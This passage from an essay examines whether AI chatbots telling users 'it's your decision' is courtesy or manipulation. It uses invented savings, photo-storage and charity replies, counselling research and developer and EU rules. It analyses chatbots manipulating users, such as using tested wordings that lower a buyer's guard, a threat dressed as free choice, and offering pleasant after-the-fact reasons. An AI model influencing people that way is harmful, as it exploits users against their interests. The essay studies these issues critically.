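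Klenk's account suggests asking whether the company would keep the sentence if acceptance fell, but taken literally, this test is too strict. If a charity dropped a line that was losing it half its income, that would not show that it had been manipulating donors. It is fairer to ask whether the company would keep the sentence if it lost only reluctant people, like the six in the example who came to regret accepting, because a company that wants people to choose freely should be glad to lose them.

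The hidden-influence account suggests asking whether the AI system could give its reason for the reminder that the user is free to refuse without spoiling the reminder's effect. It could if the reason were "I said it because I can't see your whole situation," but not if it were "I said it because people who read it buy more."

Here are three invented replies. A savings assistant writes, "Your account pays no interest, so I'd move £50 a month into one that does. It's up to you, and nothing changes if you leave things as they are." A photo-storage service writes, "The yearly plan is our best value. You're completely free to say no, but we delete your photos tonight." A charity's chatbot writes, "Could you give £5 to the children's hospital? You're free to refuse. If you'd rather not, just type 'no thanks' and I won't ask again."

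| Test | Savings assistant | Photo storage | Charity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is refusal free of cost? | Yes, apart from the lost interest, which it mentions | No, the user loses her photos | Yes, apart from any awkwardness |
| Does it drop the matter after a no? | Only its next message can show | Only its next message can show, but the deadline is a bad sign | It promises to |
| Would the company keep the line if only reluctant people stopped accepting? | Unknown | Probably not | Probably, since it makes refusing easier |
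| Could it state its reason? | Yes: the money is the user's | Hardly: the line softens a threat | Yes: people find it hard to refuse a hospital |

The photo-storage reply fails on its wording alone. If the deadline is real, the company should mention it, but then it shouldn't call the choice completely free. The savings reply looks fine, but nobody can tell from the text whether it came from a bank that earns commission on the recommended account and chose the wording by testing. The best evidence for the third test is the company's own records. If the company tried wordings that made refusing easier and dropped every one of them, the reply fails.

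The chatbot's own explanation for the reminder is weaker evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible and pleasant reason for any sentence, whether or not that reason is related to why its developers trained it to write that way.

The charity's reply does best because it gives the user words for refusing. In the Cornell experiments, people given such words felt somewhat freer than people told that they could refuse, and they may have complied slightly less. A company that supplies the words risks a slightly lower acceptance rate, which makes its assurance that users can refuse more believable than a bare reminder. The words have to be neutral, though. Some websites label the button for declining a discount with something like "No, I prefer to pay full price", which gives users words for refusing that are embarrassing to use.

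### Autonomy statements in counselling

Counsellors have used freedom reminders for decades, usually without selling anything. In motivational interviewing, which the psychologists William Miller and Stephen Rollnick developed, the counsellor helps people with problems such as heavy drinking to voice their own reasons for changing, rather than arguing for change herself. She also makes a point of telling them that the decision is theirs.

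Researchers assess these sessions with a coding manual, the *Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity* code, whose fourth version Theresa Moyers and two colleagues wrote in 2014. Trained listeners count certain kinds of remark in a recording. One kind, "emphasizing autonomy", covers remarks that clearly place responsibility for deciding about change with the client and stress the client's control and freedom of choice. Telling a drinker that nobody can make him stop would count, but telling him that he is capable of stopping would not, because that is about his confidence. A phrase like "you can do it" mixes autonomy with confidence, and chatbot researchers could borrow the code's distinction between them.

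The listeners judge what the counsellor said, not why she said it. Her motives are mixed, since she wants the client to drink less and emphasises his freedom partly because she believes it helps.

There is little evidence that reminding people of their freedom helps. In 2016, Timothy Apodaca and colleagues studied sessions about alcohol between 92 college students and eight therapists, looking at what students said straight after each kind of therapist remark. Students were more likely to talk in favour of changing after affirmations, open questions and reflections (remarks that repeat or develop what the student has said). Remarks emphasising the student's control did not reliably have this effect.

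That doesn't show that such remarks are useless. Therapists may well make them when a student has just become defensive, which would make the remarks look less effective than they are. The remarks may also have been too rare in 92 sessions for an effect to be detected. A 2014 meta-analysis by Molly Magill and colleagues found a correlation of 0.26 between counsellors' use of the recommended methods and clients' talk in favour of change. But those methods include much more than autonomy statements, and clients' talk in favour of change did not reliably predict whether they went on to change.

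Counselling is useful as a model of how to use freedom reminders well, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence that they improve decisions. Miller and Rollnick (2009), in *Ten Things that Motivational Interviewing Is Not*, insist that motivational interviewing is not a way of tricking people into doing what you want. The counsellor normally gains nothing from the client's answer, the client has a whole conversation in which to disagree, and a good counsellor who hears "I don't want to stop" explores that answer instead of repeating the request. A chatbot that sells subscriptions could copy the counsellor's reminder exactly without meeting any of these conditions.

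### Developers' rules and European law

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, commits OpenAI not to allow their use for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. The company revises the document often. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an update on 18 August 2026 that dealt with teenagers, false premises and the limits of what models can do, and mention no change on manipulation. The tracking site Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a further update dated 29 October.

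OpenAI has made two more specific commitments that bear on freedom reminders. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid steering them with an agenda. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that does the user no good. ChatGPT could end advice with "it's up to you" without breaking either commitment, but OpenAI would break the second if it chose that line because it sold more subscriptions.

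It is less clear what other companies that build on OpenAI's models may do. Most of the Model Spec is defaults that developers can override, so a retailer can have its chatbot recommend the retailer's own products. The commitment against manipulation still applies to the retailer, but testing which closing lines sell more can count as manipulation under Klenk's account and usually doesn't under the trickery account. OpenAI also says that its models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

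Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, is more specific about methods of persuasion. Claude should change people's minds only by legitimate methods such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It should not use techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. Anthropic adds a rule of thumb, close to the fourth test, that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong.

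A reminder that tells people the decision is theirs is compatible with this, unless Claude adds it to lower a buyer's guard. A reminder used that way offers no evidence or argument and relies on the buyer not knowing its purpose. Businesses that deploy Claude may customise it but may not use it to manipulate users against their interests. Because the rule refers to users' interests, the outcome for the user matters, so a business in case A would have a better defence than one in case B.

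Both companies want their models to respect people's autonomy, and a model trained to do so will probably say "it's your decision" often, without anyone having tested its effect. In that case, courtesy would be the closest match among the motives in the table, even if the phrase also raised acceptance.

European law sets a much higher bar. Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques only if three further conditions hold. The technique must have the aim or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. It must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

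An ordinary freedom reminder falls well short of this threshold. It gives people a true and relevant fact, so a regulator would struggle to show that it impaired an informed decision. In the invented example, 15 more people in 100 accept because of the reminder, which is evidence that it changes decisions, but nobody could identify those 15. The harm would also have to be significant. A £5 donation wouldn't meet that test, but a loan that someone can't repay might.

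The lawmakers did not adopt the hidden-influence view, since the Act's preamble also covers people who are aware of a technique but still can't control or resist it. Nor does the preamble require that a company intended the harm. A lender whose chatbot told struggling borrowers that they were completely free to refuse, while concealing what the loan would cost them, could well fall under the ban. The main reason would be the concealment, with the reminder as one part of the deception.

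The photo-storage company is more likely to breach the EU's older directive on unfair commercial practices, which also covers misleading and aggressive selling to consumers and doesn't require significant harm.
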